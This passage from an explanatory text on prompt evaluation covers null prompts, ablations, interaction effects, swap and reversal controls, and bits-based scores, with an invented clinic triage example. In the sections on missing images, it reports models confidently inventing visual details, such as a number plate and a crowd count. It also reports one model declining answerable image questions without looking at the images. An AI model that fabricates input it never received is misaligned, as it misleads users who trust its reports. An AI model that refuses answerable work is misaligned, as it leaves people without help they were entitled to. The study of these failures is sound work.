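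If the real prompt goes through a template, the null prompt needs it too. The template changes a model's default answers, so a comparison in which only the real prompt has one would mix the template's effect with the effect of the prompt's content. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers described time as a river or a weaver when the template was used, but without it the answers also included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

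### Noise in place of brain recordings

Random noise works well as a null for systems that turn a signal into text. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, and several research groups have trained models to turn these recordings into the sentences a person was reading. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated an influential design that feeds the recordings into BART, a pretrained language model. They trained one version on real recordings and another on random numbers, then tested each on both kinds of input. The scores below are BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the correct sentence.

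| Training input | Test input | Model writes freely | Model sees the correct preceding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

The version that never received a real recording scored at least as high as the one that did. Earlier work obtained higher scores, as the last column shows, because the test gave the model the correct preceding words at each step. This leakage nearly tripled the score whatever the input. Without those words, the EEG version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" for a sentence from a film review. Another language model, T5, scored slightly higher with recordings than with noise throughout (16.64 against 15.54), but that gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between training runs.

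Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tried eight models on the same recordings and again found no reliable difference between EEG and noise. They then made a new dataset in which people silently repeated the same sentences over several days. This time they measured the correlation between the model's numerical representation of a recording and a standard representation of the sentence, rather than comparing words. The BART system reached 14.92% with recordings and 5.96% with noise.

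This suggests that EEG carries some usable information about language, but the baseline looks doubtful. For all eight models, the noise scores on the new dataset match those on the old one to two decimal places. That would be very unlikely with different sentences, so the noise scores may have carried over from the old dataset. If so, the EEG and noise conditions differ in dataset as well as in signal.

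### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) used a frame-only null for models that accept images, keeping the question and leaving out the picture. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without an image or any mention that it was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer acknowledged the missing image or expressed any doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

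The details the models invented were often very specific. When asked about missing photographs, Gemini 3 Pro gave a car's number plate as BYR 3342 and said a crowd had exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. So a specific detail in an output is not evidence that the input supplied it.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The clinic's figure of 83% is the same kind of ratio.

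The mirage score overstates what the models can work out from the questions, because it includes lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice test in microscopy, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, which gives a mirage score of 71%. If every question has five options, random guessing would get 20% right, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the mirage score to 57%. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get half right. Leakage also raised accuracy without images, because the instructions named the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro did better without images when the name was included. Even so, much of the models' accuracy didn't depend on the images.

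Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this to how such models learn. Training reduces a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the right answer. They prove that the best model that ignores the image falls short of the best one that uses it by exactly

loss(ignores image) − loss(uses image) = I(answer; image | question)

The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer when the question is already known. If the answer is mostly predictable from the question, this quantity is close to zero, and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. The training data also contains no questions with missing images, so the model never learns to decline them. The image's contribution depends heavily on the subject. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, seeing the image raised accuracy by 1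 to 77 percentage points.

### Announcing that something is missing

Many benchmark designers tell the model that the content is missing, which may seem more honest. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 by adding an instruction that mentioned the missing image and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On one of them, which covers 30 subjects, it fell in 23 subjects and rose in five.

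They suggest that the model works differently when it assumes that an image exists. One model isn't enough to establish that, and the instruction changed several things at once: it said that the image was missing, invited a guess and asked for a reason. But the result does show that telling the model the image is missing adds content to the prompt. A benchmark designer who does this to find questions that models can answer without the picture will miss some of them. The clinic's null prompt should likewise leave out the details without comment, because adding "I can't tell you anything about the clinic" could produce blank fields or questions and lower the 7.5.

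### When newer models notice the gap

Some newer models still answer without a suitable image. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models matching, unrelated and black pictures. They report errors as a share of all inputs, a quarter of which were valid. Converted to a share of the invalid inputs, the rates of answering without expressing doubt were 97% for GPT-5.4, 92% for Kimi K3 and 76% for Claude Opus 4.8. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because an answer that correctly described an unrelated picture could count as an error. Ahmed and colleagues, who didn't count such answers, still found rates of 45% to 88% for ten open models.

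When Miah and colleagues asked the models to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank before answering, GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted only 24% of the invalid inputs, Kimi K3 16% and Claude Opus 4.8 15%. So the models could often detect invalid inputs, but rarely flagged them unless they were instructed to check.

The newest models seem to do better without such a request, at least in one quite different setting. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests tool-using agents on questions about changes in satellite images, and some of the questions lack the evidence needed for an answer. Ten models declined in at least 30 of 36 runs on those questions, including Claude Opus 5.5 (35) and GPT-6.1 Sol (36). The older Gemini 3 Flash declined in five. But declining doesn't always show good judgement. GPT-6.1 Sol also declined in 30% of its runs on questions about recognising what the images show, usually without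 having looked at an image.

This better behaviour makes the null-prompt control harder to use, because a refusal scores zero on every feature. Suppose the clinic's model replied to the frame-only prompt by asking for details in 20 of its 50 runs, and met an average of 7.5 clauses in the other 30. The overall average would fall to 4.5, and the apparent contribution of the clinic's details would triple from 1.5 clauses to 4.5, even though the model's default protocol hadn't changed.

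Refusals therefore need to be reported separately. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in testing 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, on questions about laboratory images. It reruns every question without its images and interprets accuracy separately from how often a model acknowledges that evidence is missing. The manager could likewise report the 20 refusals and average the other 30 outputs. That average recovers the 7.5 as long as the refusals are unrelated to what the model would have written.

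Refusal rates vary too much for any standard correction to work. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which asks about several views of one scene, three open models never refused a question when the images were missing. A fourth, Gemma 4 31B, refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting.

### When the two scores are close

A null control measures what the content adds to the defaults, which may understate how much the content influences the output. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents 18 biology questions and the data needed to answer them. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it, a gain of 12 points. Zhang and Li then edited the data files, first to remove the evidence for the right answer and then to make a different answer correct. In 41% of cases, the agents gave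 the right answer on the original data and also responded properly to both changes. The 12-point gain greatly understates how often the data guided the answers, because in many cases the agents would have reached the same answer without it. The percentages are rough because there were only 18 questions, but the gap between 12 and 41 is wide.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether a model's internal activations show if an answer depends on the image. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. If the model's response without the image was that it couldn't answer, they counted its answer with the image as based on the image. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell the two kinds apart from the model's activations while the image was present. On radiology questions, a probe given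 one answer at a time was right 75% of the time for one open model and 72% for another, where chance is 50%. A probe that compared matched pairs of answers was right 97% and 96% of the time.

The probes performed worse on benchmarks where the question's wording reveals more about the answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from learned text patterns alone, while in others the model builds an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They leave the causal tests to later work. Their labels also wrongly count an answer as mirage-like if the model examines an X-ray but reaches the same answer it would have given without it.

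The clinic's standard clauses raise the same difficulty. Scores of 7.4 and 7.3 show that the manager could leave out every detail about the clinic and still get those clauses, but they don't show that the prompt can't change them. If the manager told the model that the ambulance service, not the nurse, asks about chest pain, the protocol might well omit that question.

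## Removing, swapping and contradicting parts of the prompt

In the frame-only comparison, the clinic's details account for 1.4 of the four counter-default clauses, but that comparison removes all the details at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. To find out, the manager can change one piece of the prompt at a time and keep the model, the number of runs and the scoring questions the same. The manager can remove the piece, which is called an ablation, or replace, rearrange or reverse it, and then measure how the output changes.

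| Design | What the manager types | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one part out | The full prompt without "rural" | What the part adds to the rest of the prompt |
| Change one word | "city-centre" instead of "rural" | The difference between the two words |
| Shuffle | The same words in random order | Word order, apart from vocabulary |
| Paraphrase | The same request in other words | Exact wording, apart from meaning |
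| Swap | Another clinic's prompt, scored against this clinic's clauses | This clinic's details, apart from the effect of any details |
| Ask for the opposite | "The ambulance service, not the nurse, asks about chest pain" | Whether the prompt can override a default |

### Leaving one part out

Suppose the manager divides the clinic's details into two parts. The rural part is the word "rural" and the hints about driving after dark and checking on older callers. The nurse part is the lone nurse, the night shift and the hint about safety. Removing both leaves "Write a telephone triage protocol for a clinic", which is almost the same as the frame-only prompt. With 50 outputs from each version, the invented counts are:

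| Counter-default clause | Full prompt | Without the rural part | Without the nurse part | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 31 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Volunteer driver | 22 | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| Quarry's medic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Morning calls | 27 | 9 | 24 | 8 |
| Average clauses per output | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Removing the rural part costs 0.9 clauses and removing the nurse part costs 0.8, which adds up to 1.7. Yet removing both costs only 1.4. The separate drops exceed the joint drop because some content needed both cues, so it disappears whichever part the manager removes, and the sum counts it twice. The excess is the interaction between the parts:

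I = Y(both) − Y(rural part only) − Y(nurse part only) + Y(neither) = 1.6 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.3

Y is the average number of clauses per output. A figure of 0.3 clauses per output comes to 15 appearances over 50 outputs, and the locked door and the volunteer driver account for 13 of them. That is plausible for the door, since locking it makes more sense if the nurse is alone and help is far away.

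An interaction is harder to measure than a difference between two averages because it combines the chance variation of four. With standard deviations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, the 95% interval for the interaction of 0.3 runs from −0.1 to 0.7, so 50 outputs per prompt are too few to rule out that the effects of the two parts simply add. With 200 per prompt, the interval would run from 0.1 to 0.5.

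Redundant parts have the opposite effect. The prompt says both "one nurse" and "alone", and if the manager deletes either, the other still conveys that nobody else is there. A manager who only deleted them one at a time might see no change and conclude that the nurse's isolation didn't matter. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) calls this an OR interaction, where one cue can stand in for another, and the earlier pattern an AND interaction, where cues work only together.

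If the manager wants a single figure for each part, one option is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what the part contributes over every order in which the parts could be added. The rural part contributes 0.6 clauses if it is added first and 0.9 if it is added second, so its value is 0.75. The nurse part's value is 0.65, and the two add up to the joint 1.4. These figures don't show that some of the content needed both parts, so it's better to report the interaction as well.

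### More than two parts

Two parts need four prompts, and every further part doubles the number. For three parts, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines the interaction as the actual score minus the baseline and the three separate effects. That remainder also contains any interactions between pairs, so it isn't purely a three-way effect. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use a formula that separates them:

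I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) × score(S′)

The sum runs over every subset S′ of the set of parts S, and |S| is the number of parts in S. With two parts, the formula reduces to the one for the clinic. The paper's example is "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner but neither word means that alone.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to AI agents: tools, planning, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-evaluation. On 100 maths problems, removing planning from the full set raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 24% to 42%. Averaged over all combinations, planning lowered accuracy by only about 6 points, so the effect of removing it depended heavily on which other components were present.

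Chance can also reverse the sign of an ablation's measured effect. On a question-answering test, removing memory from the full set raised Liu's score from 0.210 to 0.254 in one run, but the average over ten runs fell slightly, from 0.177 to 0.170.

Interactions don't always matter much, though. A formula that added up the five separate effects accounted for 92% of the variation in the question-answering scores, and including pairwise interactions made it worse at predicting combinations that weren't used to fit it. Tools had by far the largest effect, which makes it easier for a simple sum to fit well.

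Testing every combination of the clinic's 12 clauses would take 4,096 prompts. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) runs all the combinations of seven components and fits a regression to the scores. For longer prompts, *SPEX* (2025) looks for interactions without trying every combination. More simply, a manager could remove each clause once and then test only the pairs that seem likely to overlap.

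### When the gap fills itself

When part of a prompt is removed, the model often fills the gap with a default, which may happen to match the original answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a word problem about how many hours some workers need to finish a puzzle. The model usually answered 1. After the size of the puzzle and the speed of the workers were removed, there was nothing left to calculate, but four of five answers were still 1 because the model defaulted to small numbers of hours. Removing the instruction to convert units changed all five answers. The figures needed for the calculation therefore looked nearly irrelevant when judged by how often the answer changed.

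Something similar could happen at the clinic. If the manager deletes "at night", the model may still assume a night shift because the prompt mentions driving after dark. The count for the locked door would then stay high, even though the night shift is one reason for locking it.

### Leaving out half of the requirements

Yang and colleagues' experiment on unstated requirements is in effect a large ablation study. The 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks, came from developers' existing prompts, a model's brainstorming and a model's analysis of faulty outputs. The researchers arranged each set of 20 in a circle and took ten consecutive requirements for each prompt, so every requirement appeared in half of the prompts for its task. Scripts and a language model scored the outputs, and a human reviewer agreed with the model's verdicts 95.6% of the time.

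Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the most extreme case. But in the 41.1% of cases described earlier, the models still met the omitted requirement almost every time. This happened with at least one combination of model and prompt for 65% of the requirements. Results also varied from prompt to prompt more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones, so the other ten requirements influenced whether the model met the omitted one.

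The circular arrangement makes it very hard to separate the effects of two neighbouring requirements, because they are both present or both absent in 18 of 20 prompts. Requirements on opposite sides of the circle never appear together. Choosing ten requirements at random for each prompt would have avoided these problems, which matter less for averages over all 60 requirements than for the results on any single one.

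Model updates can change these results. The update that made GPT-4o's text less skimmable also made the model 14% less likely to mention customer support. Across all the updates Yang and colleagues studied, performance fell in 22.9% of cases. An ablation's results therefore apply to one version of a model, and the manager would have to repeat the ablation after an update.

Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem. With 19 requirements in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, and in about 11% of pairs, stating one lowered performance on the other by more than 5%. For example, asking for code explanations that beginners could follow lowered performance on requirements such as describing error handling by up to 41.1%. Performance also fell on some requirements without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's rate for using analogies and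 examples fell by 81.3% when the prompt contained 19 requirements instead of one. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

Deleting one instruction can make the model follow the others better, so the manager should score all 12 clauses after each removal. Yang and colleagues used this effect in a search procedure that chose which requirements to state. The procedure raised average performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. It left out 77% of the format requirements, compared with 53% of requirements overall.

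They also repeated the main experiment on health advice and lesson planning. In these tasks, models met only 25.1% of the omitted requirements almost every time, compared with 41.1% in the original tasks. Health advice is closer to the clinic's case, so the manager should probably expect less help from defaults than the headline figure suggests. But in all five tasks, people might want the omitted requirements in any text of that kind, which makes them much easier to guess than a rule about a quarry's medic.

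### Changing a word, shuffling and paraphrasing

Replacing a word avoids leaving a gap in the prompt, but the new word has associations of its own. If the manager changes "rural" to "city-centre", the model may still lock the door, this time because of crime. The count would then barely change, even if remoteness had been the reason in the original. Trying several replacements, such as "suburban" and "island", makes this kind of coincidence less likely.

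Shuffling keeps the pieces of a prompt but destroys the relations between them. In the best-known example, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied prompts that teach a task through 16 worked examples, each a text followed by its label. They replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random from the same list. Across 26 datasets and six models, each used in two ways, performance fell by only 0 to 5 points. It looked as though the models hardly used the correct pairing of texts and labels.

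Min and colleagues tested what the examples in a prompt contribute by replacing parts of them. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. The models had used the examples to learn which answers were possible and what the texts were like, and random labels from the correct list left that information in place.

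Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, confirmed that random labels do little harm and then gave every example the same label. In one task, models had to tell dogs from cats by their descriptions. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", six small models classified at most 12% of the dogs correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had a balanced set of correct labels. With nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the four models tested put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". So the labels contributed a great deal, but the 2022 test randomised only whether they were correct.

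Liu considers the nonsense-label result inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' account of prompting as inference about a hidden task. That seems too strong, because eight examples with nonsense labels are good evidence that the answer should be a nonsense word too. The models were also small and had not been trained as assistants. When Liu tried a chat model with its usual template, the effect was much weaker.

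Shuffling the words of the clinic's prompt would test something different. A capable model can probably reconstruct the request from the jumbled words, so a small drop wouldn't prove that word order is unimportant. If the model instead responded with a request for clarification, the oddness of the prompt would have caused the large drop.

Paraphrases show how much wording alone can change the output. If the averages for five paraphrases of the full prompt range from 1.4 to 1.8 clauses, wording alone could explain a drop of 0.1 after a deletion, but the drop of 0.9 for the rural part is much larger than that variation. Paraphrases need careful checking, because "a remote clinic with a single nurse on nights" may hint at danger more strongly than the original.

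Identical outputs don't guarantee that the model responded to the prompts in the same way. Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models with trivial changes to multiple-choice prompts, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". Most of the important interactions between words changed sign, or at least doubled or halved, even when the final answer stayed the same. This is limited evidence about the models' inner workings, because the formula for these interactions can describe any set of scores exactly, however the model produces them. It also relies on scores for sentences with words masked out, which are unusual inputs.

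### Swapping in another prompt

A swap control separates the effect of this clinic's details from the effect of including any details at all, since the frame-only prompt lacks both. The manager could ask for a protocol for an island clinic where two nurses share the night shift, patients shouldn't travel in storms and parents of small children need reassurance. She could then score the outputs against the original clinic's clauses. If they meet 0.5 of the four counter-default clauses on average, compared with 0.2 for the frame-only prompt, then 0.3 of the 1.4-clause difference between the full and frame-only prompts came from describing a small clinic at night, and the other 1.1 depended on this clinic's details.

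The result of swapping the prompt depends on the substitute. If the original is about triage at a rural clinic with a lone nurse, a prompt about another such clinic would share much of its content, so the comparison would understate what the original contributed. A cake recipe would share almost none of that content and would make almost any triage prompt look informative. Using several substitutes of the same length and type shows how much the choice matters.

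An early study with substitute instructions seemed to show that their meaning had little effect on how well models performed. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It used more than 30 templates. Some described the task properly, some asked for a different task (such as deciding whether the text was sports news), and some contained an irrelevant remark (such as that boiling bonito flakes too long makes the stock too strong). With a few training examples, models learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from proper ones. Some templates that asked for a different task worked just as well, even for the largest version of GPT-3. Templates with no text besides the two sentences did far worse.

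In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues then gave similar prompts to people. When the instruction was irrelevant, people mostly judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, just as the models did. The pair of sentences and the yes-or-no choice were apparently enough to suggest the task. Good performance with an irrelevant instruction is therefore not evidence that a model can't read instructions.

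The follow-up also improved the test of misleading instructions. Webson and colleagues chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the reader had done. People did the task they were given. Older models often did the inference task instead, while GPT-4 behaved more like people, though not consistently. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it still judged whether one followed from the other. The 2021 result is therefore weak evidence about current models, but the rule for choosing test items is still useful. The clinic's swap works best if the two clinics' rules contradict each other, as when one locks its door at night and the other leaves it open.

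### Asking for the opposite of the default

If removing an instruction changes nothing, the model may have ignored it, or it may do the same thing by default. Asking for the opposite distinguishes these cases. Suppose the nurse asks about chest pain in 49 of 50 protocols, both with and without the instruction. The manager then changes the prompt to say that the ambulance service, not the nurse, asks about chest pain. If the nurse still asks in only four of 50 outputs, the prompt can control this clause, and the original instruction was redundant. If the nurse still asks in 45, the default is overriding the prompt.

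Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, define such a default formally. They split the input into a task description T and data D, and say that the data induces a strong prior if removing the task description barely changes the distribution of outputs:

p(output | T, D) ≈ p(output | D)

For example, they asked GPT-4o in September 2024 for all the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13. It left out 13 but included 26, presumably because 26 so often follows 25.

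They also turned the ablation into a remedy. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the task description and once without it, and the method exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = score(T, D) + α × (score(T, D) − score(D))

A larger α gives the task description more influence. This improved results in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task, by a median of 40 percentage points. So the task description often affects the probabilities even when the model follows its default, and an evaluator who looks only at the final text will miss this effect.

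Flipping the labels in worked examples is a harsher test than randomising them, because the examples then consistently show the wrong answer. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that flipped labels cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 79.3% to 52.8% across eight tasks. On film reviews, the model followed the flipped labels only about half the time, so the examples disrupted its default without replacing it. Results vary by model and task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested could learn flipped labels on some tasks, and Krishna Kumar cites 2023 work in which only the large models could.

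*Inverse IFEval* (2025) applies the same idea to ordinary instructions. Its 1,012 questions ask for things that training discourages, such as code without comments, deliberately wrong answers, or advice without lists or paragraph breaks. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 75.7%, and a small Qwen3 model scored lowest at 30.4%. The reasoning version of that Qwen3 model scored 49.2%. Scores also varied by type of request. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 72% for code without comments and zero for deliberately wrong answers. Newer models would probably do better, but a single overall score would still not show differences like these.

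Reversed instructions can be so strange that the model no longer treats the request as normal. If asked for a triage protocol that never mentions chest pain, the model might refuse or add a warning because the omission would be dangerous. That response would reveal more about its safety training than about its ability to follow the prompt. The manager could avoid this problem with a harmless reversal, such as asking for a protocol without headings or one that takes the caller's phone number last.

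### Narrowing the input step by step

An evaluator can also reduce the input gradually, rather than removing a part entirely as an ablation does. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with programs that reconstruct pictures from brain scans, including Brain-Diffuser, one of the methods that Shirakawa and colleagues tested with shuffled data. A scan provides about 14,000 measurements from the visual areas of the brain. BrainBits compresses them into a much shorter list of numbers, trains the program to make the best use of that list, and repeats this for lists of different lengths.

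With only 50 numbers, Brain-Diffuser reached between 75% and 100% of its original score, depending on the similarity measure. Those 50 numbers overlapped so much that about 16 independent ones captured nearly all their variation. The image generator therefore supplied most of the detail in the pictures and needed only a little information from the brain.

The method also sets a floor and a ceiling for scores. Mayo and colleagues found the floor by training the system on random noise instead of scans. They found the ceiling by giving the generator the true features of the target picture, as Shirakawa and colleagues also did. On a measure that compares the content of two pictures, the floor was 0.48 and the ceiling was 0.88. The system could therefore reach 0.48 without any brain data, even though that score would look respectable on a scale from 0 to 1.

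A program that turns scans into text produced a similar result. One person was scanned while listening to a story about two college graduates who had moved to Florida. When the scan was compressed to a single number, the program wrote about someone crying in a bathroom. With 100 numbers, it wrote about a woman who had moved out of state for college. Both texts were equally fluent, but only the second had much to do with the story.

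For the clinic, the floor is the frame-only prompt's 0.2 clauses. To find the ceiling, the manager could paste the whole protocol into the prompt. Suppose the outputs then meet 3.8 of the four counter-default clauses. The real prompt's share of the available range is

(1.6 − 0.2) / (3.8 − 0.2) = 39%

Between these limits, the manager could shorten the 27 words of detail to 16, eight and four, and see when each clause disappears. BrainBits looks for the best compression at each length, so the manager should try several summaries of each length, pick the best on one batch of outputs and score it on a fresh batch. If four words do almost as well as 27, the other 23 added little for this model.

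BrainBits requires retraining the system for every length. It also compresses the scan only by taking weighted sums, so a better compression method might need even fewer numbers. It works poorly when the full system scores barely above the floor, as the text program did, because there is little performance to lose as the input shrinks.

### How much of the variation the prompt explains

Instead of testing particular parts of a prompt, an evaluator can collect outputs from many prompts and models and ask where the differences come from. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave ten prompts to 12 models, 100 times each, which made 12,000 outputs. Every prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle. The researchers scored the originality of the ideas, using an automated scorer, and fluency, which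 is the number of ideas. They then split each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + model–prompt interaction + remainder

The remainder is the variation between runs of the same model on the same prompt. The shares of the total variance were:

| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
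| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The prompts had little effect on fluency, the number of ideas per answer, because none of them asked for more or fewer ideas. GPT-5.1 produced more than 150 ideas per answer and Gemini 3 Pro about 14, so the number depended mostly on the model. The same prompt also had different effects on different models. Telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet helped Gemma 3 27B far more than Llama 3.3 70B.

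The 36.43% also depends on the choice of prompts. Five of the ten used distinct strategies, such as the creative persona or a warning against generic ideas. Four were small variations on the plain request, including a rewording and a version with spelling mistakes, and they scored close to it on originality. The share would have been near zero if all ten prompts had been rewordings, and larger if they had all used strongly contrasting strategies. Haase and colleagues give a narrow 95% interval of 35.82% to 37.14%, but they calculated it by resampling outputs within each pairing of model and prompt, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty from choosing these ten prompts and this one task.

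For the clinic's two original prompts, the share of variation explained by the choice of prompt depends heavily on what the manager measures. For the counter-default clauses, the averages were 1.6 and 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.49 between prompts. The standard deviations were 0.9 and 0.4, which gives about the same variance within prompts, so the choice of prompt explains half of the variation. For the eight standard clauses, where the averages were 7.4 and 7.3, it explains less than 1%.

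## Measuring the prompt's contribution in bits

Clause counts depend on which clauses the manager thought to list. An evaluator can avoid making a list by using the model's own probabilities for the whole text. This means taking one output and comparing how likely that exact text is after the prompt and after a baseline, such as the frame-only prompt:

contribution in bits = log₂ P(output | prompt) − log₂ P(output | baseline)

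Each bit is a factor of two, so a score of 3 means that the prompt makes the output eight times as likely as the baseline does, and a score of −3 means that it makes the output one-eighth as likely. Statisticians call this kind of score pointwise mutual information, "pointwise" because it applies to one prompt and one output, whereas ordinary mutual information is an average over many pairs.

### Adding up the tokens

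The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the score has one term for each token:

score = Σ log₂ [ P(yᵢ | prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / P(yᵢ | baseline, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ]

The evaluator runs the finished output through the model twice, once after each prompt, without generating any new text. The software records each token's probability given the text before it. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) adds a term of the same kind for the end marker. Without that term, the sum would also cover longer texts that begin with this output.

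With invented probabilities, four words from a clinic draft could score like this:

| Token | After the full prompt | After the frame-only prompt | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4% | 1% | 2.0 |
| the | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| door | 32% | 1% | 5.0 |
| locked | 80% | 40% | 1.0 |
| All four | 0.512% | 0.0016% | 8.3 |

Most of the score comes from "door". The words "Keep the door" make "locked" likely whatever the prompt was. Similarly, once a draft has mentioned the locked door, a later reminder about it is nearly as likely after the frame-only prompt as after the full one. The bits therefore show where information from the prompt first appears, but not every passage it affects.

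Small errors add up over a long text. A 1,200-token output needs 2,402 probabilities, including those for the end marker. If each logarithm is off by 0.01 bits, the total could be off by as much as 24 bits, although random errors would mostly cancel out. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens when sampling, which gives any text containing a discarded token a probability of zero. Pass turned this filtering off for that reason.

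### 12 bits or 300

Suppose the manager scores one 900-word output from the 32-word prompt and gets these invented figures:

| What comes before the output | log₂ probability of the output |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | −1,100 |
| Frame-only prompt | −1,112 |
| Empty chat turn | −1,400 |

The full prompt contributed 12 bits relative to the frame-only prompt, which means it made the output 4,096 times as likely. It contributed 300 bits relative to the empty turn, a factor of about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Both figures are correct because they use different baselines. Of the 300 bits, 288 came from asking for a triage protocol at all and 12 from the clinic's details. A manager who says that the details conveyed the protocol should report the 12-bit figure.

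The remaining 1,100 bits come from the random draws that picked this exact wording.

The score also varies from output to output. Its average over everything the full prompt could produce can't be negative, but a single output can easily score below zero. The manager should therefore average over all 50 outputs. Reporting only the highest score would be another case of selection.

The manager can also score a text that the model didn't write, such as the clinic's own protocol. The protocol's sentence about the quarry's medic would probably contribute about zero bits, because neither prompt makes it more likely. This tests the manager's claim more directly than scoring the model's drafts, which may not mention the medic.

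### Why a set of prompts caps the score

Another possible baseline is the average over a set of K equally likely prompts that includes the real one:

P(output | baseline) = [ P(output | prompt 1) + … + P(output | prompt K) ] / K

None of these terms can be negative, so the average is at least P(output | real prompt) / K. The output is therefore at most K times as likely under the real prompt as under the baseline, and the score can't exceed log₂ K. With 20 prompts, the cap is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, which is the information needed to identify one prompt out of 20 with certainty.

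If the other 19 prompts all give the clinic's output a log₂ probability of −1,112, the score is 4.32 bits, almost exactly the cap. If one of the 19 is a close paraphrase that gives −1,101, the score falls to 3.7 bits, because the output could plausibly have come from either prompt. A larger set allows a higher score. With 1,000 prompts, 999 of them at −1,112, the score would be 9.7 bits, and as the set grows further it approaches the 12 bits of the frame-only comparison.

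Scores measured against an empty prompt or a frame-only prompt have no such cap, because neither baseline is an average that includes the real prompt. The output can be arbitrarily unlikely under either one, so the score can be arbitrarily high. The same prompt and output can therefore score 300 bits against one baseline and 4.32 bits against another, so a figure in bits means little unless the evaluator also states the baseline.

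*An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) uses an averaged baseline to choose between 20 wordings of a task. It picks the wording for which the model's answer depends most on the question, averaged over 500 questions. With the largest GPT-3 model, this closed 90% of the gap between the average wording's accuracy and the best one's, without using any correct answers. The number of possible answers can cap the average dependence even lower. If a film review can only be positive or negative, the average can't exceed one bit.

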